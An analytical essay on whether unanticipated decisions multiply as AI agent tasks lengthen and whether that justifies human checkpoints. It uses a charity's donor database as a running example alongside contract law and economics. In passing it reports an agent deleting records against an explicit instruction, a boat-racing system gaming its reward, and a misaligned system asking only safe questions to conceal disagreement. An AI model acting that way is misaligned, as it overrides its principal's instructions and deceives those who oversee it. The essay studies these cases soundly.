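# Unanticipated decisions in delegated tasks: do they grow with task length, and do they justify checkpoints?

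## What is claimed, and the terms it needs

Delegating a task means giving it to someone else to do. The person delegating usually gives instructions first, but questions then come up that the instructions do not answer. For example, a builder may dig up a drain that is not on any plan, or a translator may find a joke that has no equivalent in the other language. Whoever is doing the work then has to choose, or stop and ask. Contract law has rules for such gaps, and the same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that people set to work for minutes or hours with nobody watching each step.

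One argument about AI agents is that unanticipated decisions multiply as tasks get longer and more open-ended, so people should prefer short tasks, with a human looking at the work in between, to long runs in which the agent decides everything alone. This argument raises two questions. The first is whether the number of such decisions grows with the task, and how fast. The second is whether that growth, if it occurs, is a reason to prefer short tasks. The two questions need separate answers, though it is easy to assume that answering the first also answers the second.

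Suppose a British charity's financial year begins on 1 September. In October, its director asks an AI agent for a chart of last quarter's donations, a task that would take a skilled person about an hour. Almost immediately, the agent has to decide what "last quarter" means. It could mean July to September by the calendar, or June to August by the charity's accounts. The agent then finds a £40,000 bequest that makes every other bar on the chart look tiny.

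Suppose the director asks instead for a cleaned donor database with a short report, about eight hours of work. The agent has to decide when two donors are duplicates. J. Okafor and Joan Okafor at the same address might be one woman, or a mother and her daughter. The agent also has to choose which address to keep when two records for the same person give different ones.

The largest job is a new donation system, which would take a skilled person forty hours. The questions about duplicates come up again because the agent has to move the old records across. The job also raises new questions about how often the system should retry a failed card payment, which staff may see bank details, and whether lapsed donors (people who gave once and then stopped) may get emails about new appeals.

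The example doesn't prove that longer tasks involve more unanticipated decisions, because whoever invents an example also picks the decisions in it. Forty hours of typing paper donation forms into a spreadsheet might raise two questions on the first morning and none afterwards.

### The terms

The charity is the *principal*, the person or organisation that hands over the task and whose wishes determine what counts as done well. The *agent* is whoever carries out the task, whether an AI or a freelancer. An *AI agent* is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines agents similarly, as AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code.

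The *specification* is all the instructions, constraints and acceptance tests that the principal states before work starts. An *acceptance test* is a stated check that the principal uses to decide whether to accept the result, for instance that the totals on the chart match the bank statements.

A *decision point* is a moment in the work when the agent could continue in several ways and the choice among them changes the result. The colour of the bars is a decision point, even if nobody at the charity cares about it. A *consequential decision* is a decision point where the principal would object to at least one option the agent might reasonably take. Without the word "reasonably", every step would count as consequential, because an agent could always do something the director would object to, such as sending the donor list to a newspaper.

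*Open-endedness* is the extent to which a task's specification leaves unstated what would make the result good. Tasks of the same length can differ in open-endedness. "A bar chart of gifts received from June to August, by month, without bequests" and "something for the trustees on how we're doing" may both take an hour, but the second leaves more unstated.

### Four kinds of decision point

The specification may settle a decision point. If the principal wrote "use our financial year", the agent has nothing to decide about the quarter. The principal may also knowingly leave a point to the agent, as with "pick colours that print well", or may have had an answer in mind and forgotten to write it down. Finally, the question may not have occurred to anyone, as when a married couple turn out to share one email address but donate separately.

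An *unanticipated decision* is a decision point that the specification does not settle and that the principal did not knowingly leave to the agent. The principal may never have foreseen the question, or may have had an answer and forgotten to include it. The name fits the second case a little awkwardly, since the principal did anticipate the question at some stage, but an agent with only the instructions cannot tell the two cases apart.

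Contract lawyers make much the same distinction. A comment in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, describes two ways a term can come to be missing; Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints it. In the first, the parties entirely fail to foresee a situation, so they have no expectations about it and a search for their meaning is fruitless. In the second, they have expectations but do not express them, because the assumption is half conscious, the situation seems unlikely, or raising it might be unpleasant or cause delay.

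Unpleasantness fits awkwardly with the four kinds. A director might know that the trustees disagree about emailing lapsed donors and therefore not mention the question. The director has foreseen the question, remembers it, and hasn't handed it to the agent, but the agent will still end up answering it. Under the definition above, this is an unanticipated decision, though "unspoken" would be a better word.

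We can reasonably say that a specification settles a decision point when a competent reader, with the background that principal and agent actually share, would see only one acceptable way to proceed. If settling a point required an explicit sentence, specifications would settle almost nothing. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, points out that people who write tasks routinely omit requirements they expect any reader to infer, and that the omission is harmless when writer and reader share the background.

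The number of unanticipated decisions therefore depends on who carries out the task as well as on the task itself. A bookkeeper who has worked for the charity for ten years and an AI agent that has never seen its accounts can face different numbers of such decisions when given the same one-sentence instruction.

An explicit sentence may also fail to settle a point that it plainly covers. The casebook includes *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina appeal about a lease. The developer owed extra rent unless he developed the land by a certain date. The landowner thought this meant that construction of the buildings had to be at least ready to begin, while the developer thought it meant that the lots had to be prepared for building, with water and sewer lines in the ground. Each side thought the lease had settled the question, and $93,695.75 depended on which reading was right.

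*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes testing for such ambiguity by giving the specification to two engineers, or two independent language models, and checking whether their results have the same observable behaviour. A difference is good evidence that the specification left something open. Agreement is poor evidence that it was complete, since two freelancers might both chart July to September and both be wrong. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *LHAW*, where they deleted information from office tasks for AI agents. In 18 of 233 shortened tasks, the agents reliably reached the same result, and it failed the checks for the original task.

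The same paper on bootstrapping advises writers to treat whatever they have not described as intentionally undefined. That may be useful advice for writers, but it would be a very poor definition, because every gap would count as a decision that the principal knowingly left to the agent, even though the director still objects to the chart. A blanket line such as "use your judgement for everything else" has the same defect. A director who writes it hands over the sorts of question they had in mind at the time, but it is a stretch to say that they hand over the rest.

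From the ways agents failed on 33 tasks, Pu and colleagues identified four dimensions of missing information: the goal (who is the chart for?), a constraint (how long must a donor go without giving to count as lapsed?), an input (which of three exports is the current database?) and the context (who is "the team" that should receive the report?). A principal can forget or fail to foresee any of these, so the dimension doesn't show how the gap arose.

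### Hard cases

The first kind of gap is one the principal could have filled at once. A director asked on day one which quarter to use would answer in two seconds. The choice of quarter is still an unanticipated decision, because the definition depends on what the principal actually stated, even if the principal could have stated more. But a question before the work started would have removed it, so nobody needs to stop the work halfway for gaps like this one.

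A principal may form a preference only on seeing a draft. The director has no view about bequests on charts until the £40,000 bar appears, and then has a strong one. If the agent had asked earlier, the director would have had no answer ready. Including the bequest still counts as an unanticipated decision, because the specification did not settle it and the director did not leave it to the agent. It is also consequential if the objection that matters is the one the principal makes on seeing the result, and it is hard to see what other objection could matter here. If the instructions had said "include all gifts", the specification would have settled the point, and the director's objection would be a change of mind. Records of real use will tend to mix late-formed preferences with changes of mind. Anthropic had Claude classify why people interrupt its coding agent, and about 5% of interruptions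 fell under changing requirements mid-task, a label that could cover both.

Circumstances can also change partway through a task. British charities, for example, used to need a person's consent before sending them fundraising emails. A new legal exception, the charitable purposes soft opt-in, lets a charity email people without consent if they gave it their contact details while supporting it or showing interest in its work, provided it offers a way to opt out when it collects the details and in every message. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, expected the exception to begin in January 2026 (ICO, *Planning ahead*). It came into force on 5 February, and the final guidance followed on 28 April (ICO, *Charities given new flexibility to contact supporters under data law change*, 2026).

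Suppose work on the donation system began in mid-January under the instruction "follow the law on emails" and ran to the end of February. In January the instruction implied a consent box on the donation form. In February a change in the law made a second design lawful, with an opt-out box and a separate list for the people it covers, which the charity might or might not want. ICO's *How do we comply with the PECR electronic mail marketing rules?* notes that an organisation may prefer to ask for consent even where the exception applies. The change therefore created a decision point that the specification does not settle. The decision counts as unanticipated even though the regulator had announced the change in advance.

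The new rule makes little difference for lapsed donors. In the ICO's example, a supporter gave in 2025, left an email address without consenting to marketing, and has not been in touch since. The charity may not use the exception because it collected the address before 5 February 2026. The law removes that option, so neither the principal nor the agent has a decision to make. If a lapsed donor did consent years ago, the charity still has to decide whether to write.

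Finally, the agent may break an explicit instruction. For example, the director writes "do not delete any records", and the agent deletes three hundred that it thinks are copies. This is a breach, not an unanticipated decision, because the specification had settled the point. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which the agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement but later commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. Under the paper's definition, the agent weighs its choice against its own premises, which can include conclusions it drew during the work that are not in the task description.

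That detail makes unanticipated decisions harder to count. A breach can look to the agent like filling a gap, as when it reasons that these records are copies, so removing them deletes nothing. A researcher who relies on agents' own explanations will therefore count some breaches as unanticipated decisions. The distinction still matters, because a fuller specification can remove a gap but would not have protected the three hundred records.

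### Three measures of length

The database job takes a person eight hours of work. An AI agent might finish it in forty actions and twenty minutes. Human working time, number of actions and running time are different quantities, and studies of AI agents use all of them.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines task length by human working time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In a clarification, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the time a model can work alone, and METR has repeatedly corrected them. METR also stresses that the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus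 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Pu and colleagues define a long-horizon workflow as a task of dozens to hundreds of sequential actions, with a human available but burdensome to consult. Anthropic instead measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. These figures are compatible with METR's figure of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, which is the time a human would need for a task rather than the time the agent ran.

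The measures of task length do not always change together. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. A more capable model does the same work in less time, and running helper agents in parallel reduces the time further. If a new model halves the running time on the donation system, the number of questions the charity has about duplicates does not halve with it.

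Doing a task in fewer actions can hide the decisions in it. A person cleaning ten thousand donor records by hand comes across the Okafors, another doubtful pair, and a father and son with the same name, and may well call the director by the third case. An agent that writes a single matching rule settles all of these cases in one action, possibly without identifying any of them as a decision.

*Task length* means the time a skilled human would need, unless another measure is named. This measure has the advantage of not changing when models get faster, but it may not track unanticipated decisions well. METR's tasks are poorly suited to studying such decisions, because METR designs the tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR also calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so a forty-hour donation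 system is outside the reliable range.

METR defines a long task as a coherent piece of work that resists trivial splitting, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them among a thousand people. If long tasks are like this, a principal can't always follow the advice to give agents short tasks instead.

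### The argument in five premises

A *checkpoint* is a planned stop at which the principal sees the work and can redirect it before it continues, such as the director's Wednesday review of the merged donor records. *Clarification* is information the principal gives during the work to fill a gap in the specification, such as the director's answer "same person, merge them." The principal can give clarification at a checkpoint or at any other point in the work.

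The argument runs:

1. Specifications leave decisions open.
2. Unanticipated decisions increase with task length and open-endedness.
3. The agent settles some of them otherwise than the principal would.
4. The damage grows with the time until someone notices.
5. A checkpoint lets the principal notice at acceptable cost.

Therefore principals should prefer short, checkpointed tasks to long autonomous runs.

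Few people would dispute that specifications leave decisions open. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 100 software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and wrote three to seven questions per job about what the client required. They needed jobs with an incomplete opening request, so the benchmark cannot show how common such requests are, but it does show that people pay thousands of dollars for work that starts from them.

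The same study gives a reason to be cautious about claiming that unanticipated decisions grow with task length. Where clients disclosed further requirements after the opening request, on average 69.2% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. If unanticipated decisions also cluster early, a job twice as long need not contain twice as many. But Li and colleagues measured when clients mentioned requirements, and they note that the timestamps do not establish when software development began. The conversations also omit any questions that freelancers encountered while coding and settled without telling the client.

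The argument depends heavily on the premise that the agent settles some decisions differently from the principal. An agent that always chose as the principal would have chosen could meet a thousand unanticipated decisions and do no harm. A principal therefore learns little from the number of such decisions without also knowing what share of them are consequential and what share of those the agent gets wrong.

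The closest evidence on damage that grows until someone notices it concerns plain errors. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code, and the agents seldom repaired the earlier mistake. A wrong merge of donor records could plausibly spread in the same way, into the totals, the mailing list and the tax claims. But in these chains the specification determined the right answer, and hidden tests checked for it. An unanticipated decision has no such test, so the damage might last longer, or there might be less of it because several answers would have been acceptable.

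Cuadron and Gupta also tried something like a checkpoint. After each failed request, the agent received a message that verification had failed and had one chance at repair. The share of completed chains rose moderately, from 51% to 59% on average, but the share in which a working test broke along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. A program delivered the message, so the check took none of a person's time. Pu and colleagues list the drawbacks of a human check: the interruption, the delay while the work waits, and the loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. "Acceptable" in the premise about checkpoints has to cover all of these drawbacks, including the broken tests.

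The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the failure rate per request was 3 to 6% and did not fall as the chain went on. Over 20 requests, a steady 3% rate would leave 54% of chains without a failure, and a steady 6% rate would leave 29%. Long tasks can therefore fail far more often than short ones even when the hazard rate is constant, so a high failure rate on long tasks is not by itself evidence that unanticipated decisions are becoming more frequent.

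Even if unanticipated decisions grow with task length, that alone is not a reason to assign shorter tasks. If the donation system is split into forty one-hour tasks, the questions about duplicates and lapsed donors remain, and new ones arise about how each piece should fit the next. Any benefit has to come from what the director does at the thirty-nine stops between tasks. If most of the questions come up early, one long review on the first day may be more useful than the other thirty-eight stops combined.

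## Why instructions written in advance leave decisions open

Writing longer instructions usually doesn't prevent unanticipated decisions when one person delegates to another, and legal philosophers, economists and people who study work have all explained why. Even if the charity's director spent a week on the specification for the donation system, the agent would probably still have decisions to make. Some of the explanations apply to a task of any length and others depend on how long the task goes on, so they also bear on whether longer tasks leave more decisions open.

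### Rules and open texture

A state cannot give every citizen separate directions, so it needs general rules that refer to classes of people, acts and things. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that law therefore depends on a widespread ability to recognise particular acts and things as instances of those classes.

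People can usually tell whether a rule applies to a case. Hart's best-known example of a rule is a ban on vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is much less clear whether a bicycle or a toy car is. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Hart's view that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*.

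Hart argued that people who write rules can't remove the penumbra by thinking harder, because they don't know every combination of circumstances that will come up and haven't decided what they want in circumstances they have never imagined. Whoever banned vehicles presumably wanted a quiet park, but may never have considered how much quiet to give up for a child with an electric toy car. The charity's director was in the same position before the £40,000 bequest appeared on the chart.

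Adding words to an instruction helps only partly, because the new words are general terms too. Suppose the director defines a lapsed donor as someone who has made no donation for two years. The agent then finds a woman who bought a raffle ticket last spring, and a man whose monthly payment has bounced every month since 2023. The definition settles thousands of easy records, but the agent still has to decide whether a raffle ticket or a bounced payment counts as a donation.

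Brian Bix's article *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* explains that Hart saw an advantage in open texture because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its authors did not foresee. A rule that settled every case in advance might settle the unforeseen ones badly.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued against Hart that language alone could not fix even the core. He imagined people putting a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle in ordinary speech, but as Schauer explains, Fuller did not think it was plain that the rule should exclude it, or even that it counted as a vehicle for the purposes of the rule. To decide, we would have to ask what the rule was for.

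If Fuller is right, an agent can face an open decision even where the wording looks clear. "Merge records with the same name and address" covers a father and son who live together and are both called Samuel Reed. A competent bookkeeper who knows why the charity wants to remove duplicates would see keeping the records separate as the only acceptable option, even though it conflicts with the literal wording. A reader who doesn't know the purpose would either merge the records and do damage, or notice an open question that the bookkeeper didn't face.

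Neither philosopher gives any reason to think that instructions leave many decisions open. Hart's account even requires most cases to be easy, since otherwise nobody could follow the law without asking for directions. Someone typing paper forms into a spreadsheet with fixed columns may work for forty hours and meet only cases that the instructions clearly settle.

### What plans leave to the moment

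Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox, argued that even a detailed plan doesn't determine what a person does. Her argument covers plans for a single job, which can be more detailed than rules, since rules are usually written for many people at once.

Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a built-in expert system, a program meant to guide them through their copying. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she explains that the system treated users as if they were carrying out a plan. It had very little access to what they were doing, so it could not track their actions. She accepts that people make plans and find them useful, but she describes a plan as "something you refer to along the way", which people have to apply to whatever circumstances they find.

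*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1987) opens with a contrast from Thomas Gladwin's work on navigation. The European navigator begins with a course charted according to universal principles and relates each move to it. The Trukese navigator, from the islands now called Chuuk in Micronesia, begins with a destination and responds to conditions as they arise. Most discussions of delegation assume that the agent works like the European navigator. Suchman claims that all purposeful action depends on the circumstances in which people act, even when they have a chart.

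The two views differ on what a plan is. In the abstract of her thesis, Suchman describes the view then held in cognitive science, that plans come before action and prescribe it at any level of detail. On the alternative view, people derive plans from situated action, meaning action in particular circumstances. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, turned this into a distinction for AI research between plans as programs and plans as communications. Using a plan as a program means executing a procedure, while using it as a communication is like following instructions in ordinary language, where whoever follows them has to work out what they mean in the situation at hand.

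Instructions to a language model look much more like communication than like a program. The director writes "clean the donor database", and the agent has to find out what that involves in these files. In the earlier report version of *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) calls the problem of settling in advance what instructions will mean in a situation intractable.

If every action involves some judgement that no instruction can supply, then every action leaves something open, including how hard to press the copier's button. Most of these choices do not change the result, so they are not decision points, and the principal would not object to most of the rest. Suchman therefore gives good support for the claim that specifications leave something open, but much less for the claim that what they leave open matters.

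The photocopier example does show why another week spent writing instructions might not help. The system's designers knew how the machine worked but could not see the user's situation. The charity's director has a similar difficulty, because the agent will read the donor files more closely than the director ever has. But the agent may not know why the trustees want the report. Some questions only come up when somebody combines what is in the files with the reason for the report.

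### Incomplete contracts

Economists study the same problem in contracts. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls a contract incomplete if it is not as fully contingent on the "state of the world" as the parties might like. A state of the world is one way that everything uncertain about the future could turn out. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every state.

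Even very simple contracts leave exceptions unstated. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably did not intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

Maskin lists three reasons economists usually give for incomplete contracts: the parties cannot foresee or describe some contingencies, they find others too costly to write down, and a court could not verify others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that parties sometimes leave gaps deliberately. Not all of these gaps produce unanticipated decisions as defined earlier.

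| Why the contract has a gap | Example from the donation system | Is there an unanticipated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the situation | A married couple share one email address but donate separately | Yes |
| Writing the term would cost too much | There are sixty reasons why a card payment can fail, and the director covers four | Yes, unless the director knowingly leaves the rest to the agent |
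| A court could not verify compliance | The agent must read all correspondence before merging two records | No. The instruction is clear, but a breach would be hard to prove |
| The parties plan to settle the term later | The agent must ask about email consent once the new law is in force | No. The instruction is to ask |
| One party benefits from silence | A freelancer knows that the card company's fees will double and does not mention it | Yes, for the charity |

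In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988; the economist Oliver Hart, not the legal philosopher) point out that the parties to a contract may be unable to describe states of the world in enough detail for a court to verify later which one occurred. They add that the parties can partly make up for this through the contract's terms.

Courts matter less when a charity gives a job to an AI agent, because the charity isn't going to sue it, but verification still matters. If the director can't tell whether the agent read the correspondence, no acceptance test can cover the instruction to read it. Clear instructions can reduce the number of unanticipated decisions, but the principal may still have no way of knowing whether the agent followed them.

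Economists disagree about the fundamental reason contracts are incomplete. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Klein, 2013) contrasts two explanations. Transaction cost economics tends to attribute incompleteness to bounded rationality (the limits on what people can foresee and work out), while another view attributes it to uncertainty so deep that nobody can assign probabilities. Klein notes that the influential property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore had no explicit theory of incompleteness, which critics considered a major weakness.

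The effort of writing instructions is probably the most important reason in everyday delegation. The director could foresee most of the sixty ways a card payment can fail by spending an afternoon reading the payment company's manual. Skipping this may be sensible if fifty of them each happen once a year and any reasonable way of handling them would do. A specification with many gaps is therefore not necessarily a bad one.

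### From contracts to AI systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who design an AI system's *reward function*, the rule that scores its behaviour during training, face the same problem as people who write contracts. A complete contract would give the agent the right incentives in every state of the world, as would a perfect reward function. In practice, designers get it right for the circumstances they thought of. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

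Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for faulty rewards with the reasons for incomplete contracts. Designers fail to think of every circumstance, or decide that covering more of them is not worth the engineering effort. They cannot yet turn some aims into a reward. They may also release a system with an imperfect reward and plan to improve it later, much as the parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

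Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system may do well by its own measure at its designer's expense, just as a human contractor might at the principal's. Contractors have interests of their own, and much of contract theory is about making it worth their while to serve the principal. An AI system seems to have an advantage here because, in principle, it has only the goals its designer gives it. But it acts on its stated reward, which can differ from what the designer wanted.

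The more important difference is how gaps get filled. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room, and one day a vase is in its path. If the reward function does not include vases, the robot knocks the vase over, whereas a human worker with the same contract walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by *implied terms*, obligations that law and custom add to what the parties wrote. The worker knows that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or shame. Both parties know in advance that these norms exist, so they can sign a short contract without expecting disaster.

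This greatly reduces the number of decisions that a human contract leaves open. The parties never mentioned the vase, but a competent reader who shares their background sees only one acceptable way to proceed, so the specification settled the point under the definition used here.

But implied terms don't cover every case either. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody would care about a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use such cases to argue that designers can't just give an AI system a fixed list of a community's norms, because that list would be as impossible to write as a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will require systems that can consult norms outside their reward function.

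The robot in the example has no information except its reward, but a present-day language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so nobody needs to tell it that people dislike broken vases. The gap between the human worker and the machine is therefore probably much smaller for common norms than the example suggests. It is likely to remain for local facts, such as which vase is sacred or whether the trustees consider it rude to write to a widow about her late husband's donations.

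In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the contract analysis to language models. They define a contract as a model's action paired with its reward, and argue that developers cannot specify this pair for every possible input. One of their examples is a model that suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. The principal in their analysis is sometimes the developer and sometimes the user. The developer's training may leave the model with poor general habits for filling gaps, while the user's instructions leave particular gaps. Better instructions from the user can fill those gaps but don't correct the habits.

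Research on contracts also suggests that a longer specification is not always safer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying a teacher according to test scores may lead the teacher to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a principal who adds ten acceptance tests for the parts of a job that are easy to check could draw an agent's effort away from the rest if the agent treats the tests as the goal.

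### Maskin and Tirole's objection

Gaps in instructions may be unavoidable without being harmful, contrary to what this section has suggested so far. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, the economists Maskin and Tirole (1999) accept that people cannot describe every contingency, but prove what they call an irrelevance theorem. Roughly, if the parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, being unable to describe the physical circumstances in advance does not make them worse off.

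The idea is that people ultimately care about payoffs, so a contract can specify the payoffs in each case and leave the parties to fill in the physical details later. Maskin and Tirole give a simple case. A buyer will want one particular good, worth *v* to her, but neither side can say today what it will be. The contract lets the seller describe a good when the time comes. The buyer then accepts and pays *v*, or rejects and pays nothing. The seller therefore has an incentive to offer the right good, and the parties can divide the gains through a payment at the start.

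The harder problem is to make people tell the truth about payoffs that no court can check. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the standard solution with an example from Hart and Moore. A good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both parties can see the quality, and the buyer is supposed to pay what the good is worth. The contract works as follows:

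1. The buyer announces the quality. If she announces "high", she pays 14 and the matter ends.
2. If she announces "low", the seller may challenge her. Without a challenge, she pays 10.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6.
4. If she buys, the seller receives the fine as well as the price. If she refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

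If the quality is high and the buyer lies, she will buy at 6 after a challenge, because buying gives her a gain of 8 and the coin toss is worth only 7. The seller gains by challenging, receiving 15 instead of 10, and the buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by telling the truth. If the quality is low and she says so, she would refuse to buy after a challenge, because buying gives her 4 and the coin toss is worth 5. The seller would lose by challenging, so the seller doesn't challenge. In both cases the buyer does best by telling the truth, and the court never has to judge quality.

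Maskin's version of the argument adds investment. A seller spends *e*₁ on research, which raises the value *v* of the good to the buyer. The buyer spends *e*₂ on an input that lowers the seller's production cost *c*. After a similar round of announcements and challenges, the price is *v* + *c* + *k*, where *k* is a constant. The seller's payoff, after subtracting production and research costs, is *v* + *k* − *e*₁. The seller therefore keeps all the value that the research adds and spends the efficient amount on research. The buyer likewise gets the whole benefit of the lower production cost, and the contract did not have to describe the good when it was signed.

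The theorem needs several assumptions, and Maskin and Tirole state them openly:

- The parties share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of payoffs is, and about how their own efforts change the odds.
- When the time comes, both parties know the true state, and a court can check whether a proposed action is feasible.
- The right payoffs do not depend on details that nobody cares about for their own sake.
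- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate or, in the kind of model that economists typically use, they are at least slightly averse to risk.

The assumption about irrelevant details is not always harmless. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he worked and red if he shirked. Nobody enjoys the widget more or less because of its colour. If the parties could foresee the colour difference, they would pay the worker for blue widgets and protect him from bad luck with quality. If they can't, they have to tie his pay to quality, and he bears a risk that a fuller contract would have removed.

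### Replies to the theorem

Aghion and colleagues drop the assumption that both parties know the true state. They suppose that each party receives a signal that is almost always right, and that the buyer's signal is the more accurate. In an equilibrium where the buyer always reports her signal honestly, a seller who hears "low" concludes that she received the low signal. He trusts it over his own, so he does not challenge her. But then a buyer with a high signal can say "low" and pay 10 without being challenged, so the honest equilibrium breaks down, however small the chance of error. The paper extends the result to a wide class of procedures and shows that arbitrarily small doubts can introduce bad equilibria.

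Hart and Moore (1999) replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model intended to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. Maskin explains that their argument depends on renegotiation. A fine for a false challenge has to go to a third party, because the buyer would otherwise have a reason to make true challenges fail. But just before the challenger paid the fine, both parties would prefer to split the money between themselves, so the fine would no longer deter false challenges. Maskin answers that a risk-averse challenger could instead face a coin toss between paying the other party a large sum and receiving the same sum. The challenger would want to avoid the toss, even though the other party would gain nothing from it on average.

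The assumption that matters most for delegation is that people can foresee payoffs. Maskin concedes that this may well be too much to expect in reality, and that bounded rationality could be a fruitful explanation of incompleteness. Maskin and Tirole also say that transaction costs, such as the cost of foreseeing contingencies, matter in practice. They object to theories that treat people as unable to foresee events but perfectly able to calculate the value of whatever happens. Tirole (1999) discusses the same tension between assuming rationality and assuming transaction costs.

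The charity's director would probably struggle to meet this standard. Before anyone opened the database, the director would have to estimate the probability that some unknown question would arise whose wrong answer would cost £5,000, and how the agent's care would change it. A company that has commissioned two hundred similar databases might manage a decent estimate, but a director who commissions one in a career probably could not.

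Even if we accept the theorem in full, it doesn't refute the claim that specifications leave decisions open. In Maskin and Tirole's contracts, the physical details are missing at the start and somebody has to supply them later. The theorem is about whether the parties lose anything by leaving them out. The solution also requires the principal, here the buyer, to look at what the seller proposes and accept, reject or challenge it. So the theorem doesn't support a long run that the principal never examines. It is compatible with a single review near the end, provided the parties can foresee what they would lose if the work were rejected then.

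The penalties would also need rethinking for an AI agent, which has no money to lose. An agent that honestly reported what it had found would not need penalties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might one day indicate whether its goals match the human's, but they warn against merely counting its questions. A badly aligned system could ask about matters where it already agreed with the human and stay silent about the rest.

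### What human delegation shows about length

None of these theories gives a rate at which unanticipated decisions accumulate. On Hart's account, the number depends on how varied the cases are, so ten thousand similar donor records may raise fewer questions than fifty strange ones. On Suchman's account, it depends on the circumstances the agent runs into. Hart and Moore's 1999 model relies on complexity, which Maskin describes as so many possible states that the parties do no better with an elaborate contract than with none. Longer tasks will often be more varied and complex, but under these theories any resulting increase in unanticipated decisions would come from the variety and complexity rather than the length.

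Contract theory does suggest one direct effect of time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes prefer an incomplete contract because they expect to learn more later and then renegotiate. The longer a contract runs, the more the parties can learn and the more the world can change. For example, new laws or new neighbours are more likely to affect a ten-year lease than a weekend rental.

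Based on averages from the freelance conversations that Li and colleagues studied, clients added requirements after the opening request about 6.7 times as fast in the first quarter of a conversation as in the rest of it. This shows when requirements appeared within jobs, but not whether an eighty-hour job brings more of them than a forty-hour job. Requirements could cluster early whether or not longer jobs bring more of them.

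Large building and software projects last for years and produce a lot of paperwork, but the usual records don't separate the effects of unanticipated decisions from those of other causes. A cost overrun can come from an undiscovered drain, but also from a rise in steel prices or an estimate that somebody kept low to win approval. A change order, which amends the contract between a client and a builder, is a closer measure, but it may record a change of mind or the correction of a plain error, and the builder may settle many small questions without one. A list of software requirements may grow because the original request had a gap or because the client thought of something else to buy.

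Project size also makes it hard to tell whether duration causes changes to a specification. A system with eighty screens will usually take longer to build than one with twenty, and will usually need more changes. If the extra changes come from the extra screens, a principal who divided the eighty screens among four teams working at once would finish sooner but face at least as many questions. A comparison of long and short projects would then show changes rising with duration even though duration was not the cause.

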